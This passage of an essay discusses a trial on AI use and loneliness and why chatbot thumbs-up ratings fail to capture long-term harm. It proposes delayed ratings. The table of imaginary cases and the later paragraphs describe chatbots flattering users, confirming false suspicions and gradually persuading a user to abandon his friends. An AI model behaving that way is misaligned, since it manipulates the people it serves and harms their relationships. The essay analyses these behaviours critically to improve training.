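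The group that gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from being lonelier than 50% of the participants to being lonelier than about 46% of them. The group that gave up AI also met more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other group.

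Some participants explained that they had asked relatives for recipes, or talked through ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A thumbs-up on a recipe from ChatGPT can't reflect the loss of this contact. The recipe may have been excellent, and the user has no reason to think about the phone call to their mother that they didn't make. Using ChatGPT could therefore leave people a little lonelier overall, even if every reply deserved its rating.

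A general measure of wellbeing could also have missed the effect. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in people's emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, and cite two other recent studies of similar length that found limited evidence of such changes. Two weeks may be too short, or the improvement too small to detect, since the researchers designed the trial to find effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. A slight drop in loneliness may also make little difference to how people feel overall.

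There are some reasons to doubt the result. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected life without AI to be more sociable. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, compared with about $6 for the others. The trial included only people who had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who valued AI most. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, although the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this.

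Even so, the trial is better evidence about cause and effect than Anthropic's survey, in which longer-term users were no worse off. The two findings may be compatible. If people with busy social lives started using AI sooner, a survey could find that long-term users had as many friends as anyone else, even if each would have had slightly more without AI. In the trial, people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

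### Asking again later

The obvious way to improve on a thumbs-up is to ask users again once they have seen how things turned out. Four imaginary cases show when this would help:

| What the chatbot did | Rating at the time | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an angry message that ended a friendship | Up | Down |
| Warned that a business plan would lose money | Down | Up |
| Confirmed a false suspicion that colleagues were spying on the user | Up | Up |
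| Gradually persuaded the user that friends are not worth the trouble | Up | Up |

In the first two cases, the user learns something between the two ratings, when the friend stops replying or a competitor with the same business plan goes bankrupt. Training a chatbot on the later ratings would reward it less for flattering people and more for telling them things they don't want to hear. This is an improvement, and the later ratings would probably have counted against the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

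Later ratings are harder to collect and interpret than immediate ones. If 400 out of 1,000 users regret how they used a chatbot, but only 15% of them answer the follow-up survey, compared with 35% of the others, the developer would hear from 60 people with regrets and 210 without. It would conclude that 22% of users had regrets, when the true figure is 40%. The developer would also find it hard to know what to change. A thumbs-down applies to a particular conversation, whereas someone who rates their life in September may have had hundreds of conversations since March, and may also have changed jobs or broken a leg. Randomised trials can separate these causes, but only for a few versions of a chatbot at a time.

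Waiting helps in the third case only if something corrects the user's mistake. In the data Sharma et al. studied, people who had taken on false beliefs mostly kept them. A developer could tell the user the truth and ask again, but would first have to know that the user's colleagues were not spying.

In the fourth case, the user may have no false beliefs. Suppose that in March he rates his life satisfaction at 7 and thinks friendship is the most important thing in his life. By September he has stopped seeing his friends, no longer minds, and rates his life satisfaction at 8. By his March standards, he would rate it at 4. The chatbot has changed the standards he uses to rate his life, so relying on the later rating has the same flaw as judging Bob by his final standards in the formal model of influence.

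Developers could ask the user in March what he hopes his life will be like in September, and show him his answer then. He might say he was naive about his friends, and he could be right, since people sometimes outgrow bad company. But the developers would at least find out that his standards had changed, and could look at the conversations to see how. If they had asked only how satisfied he was, they would have recorded a one-point improvement.
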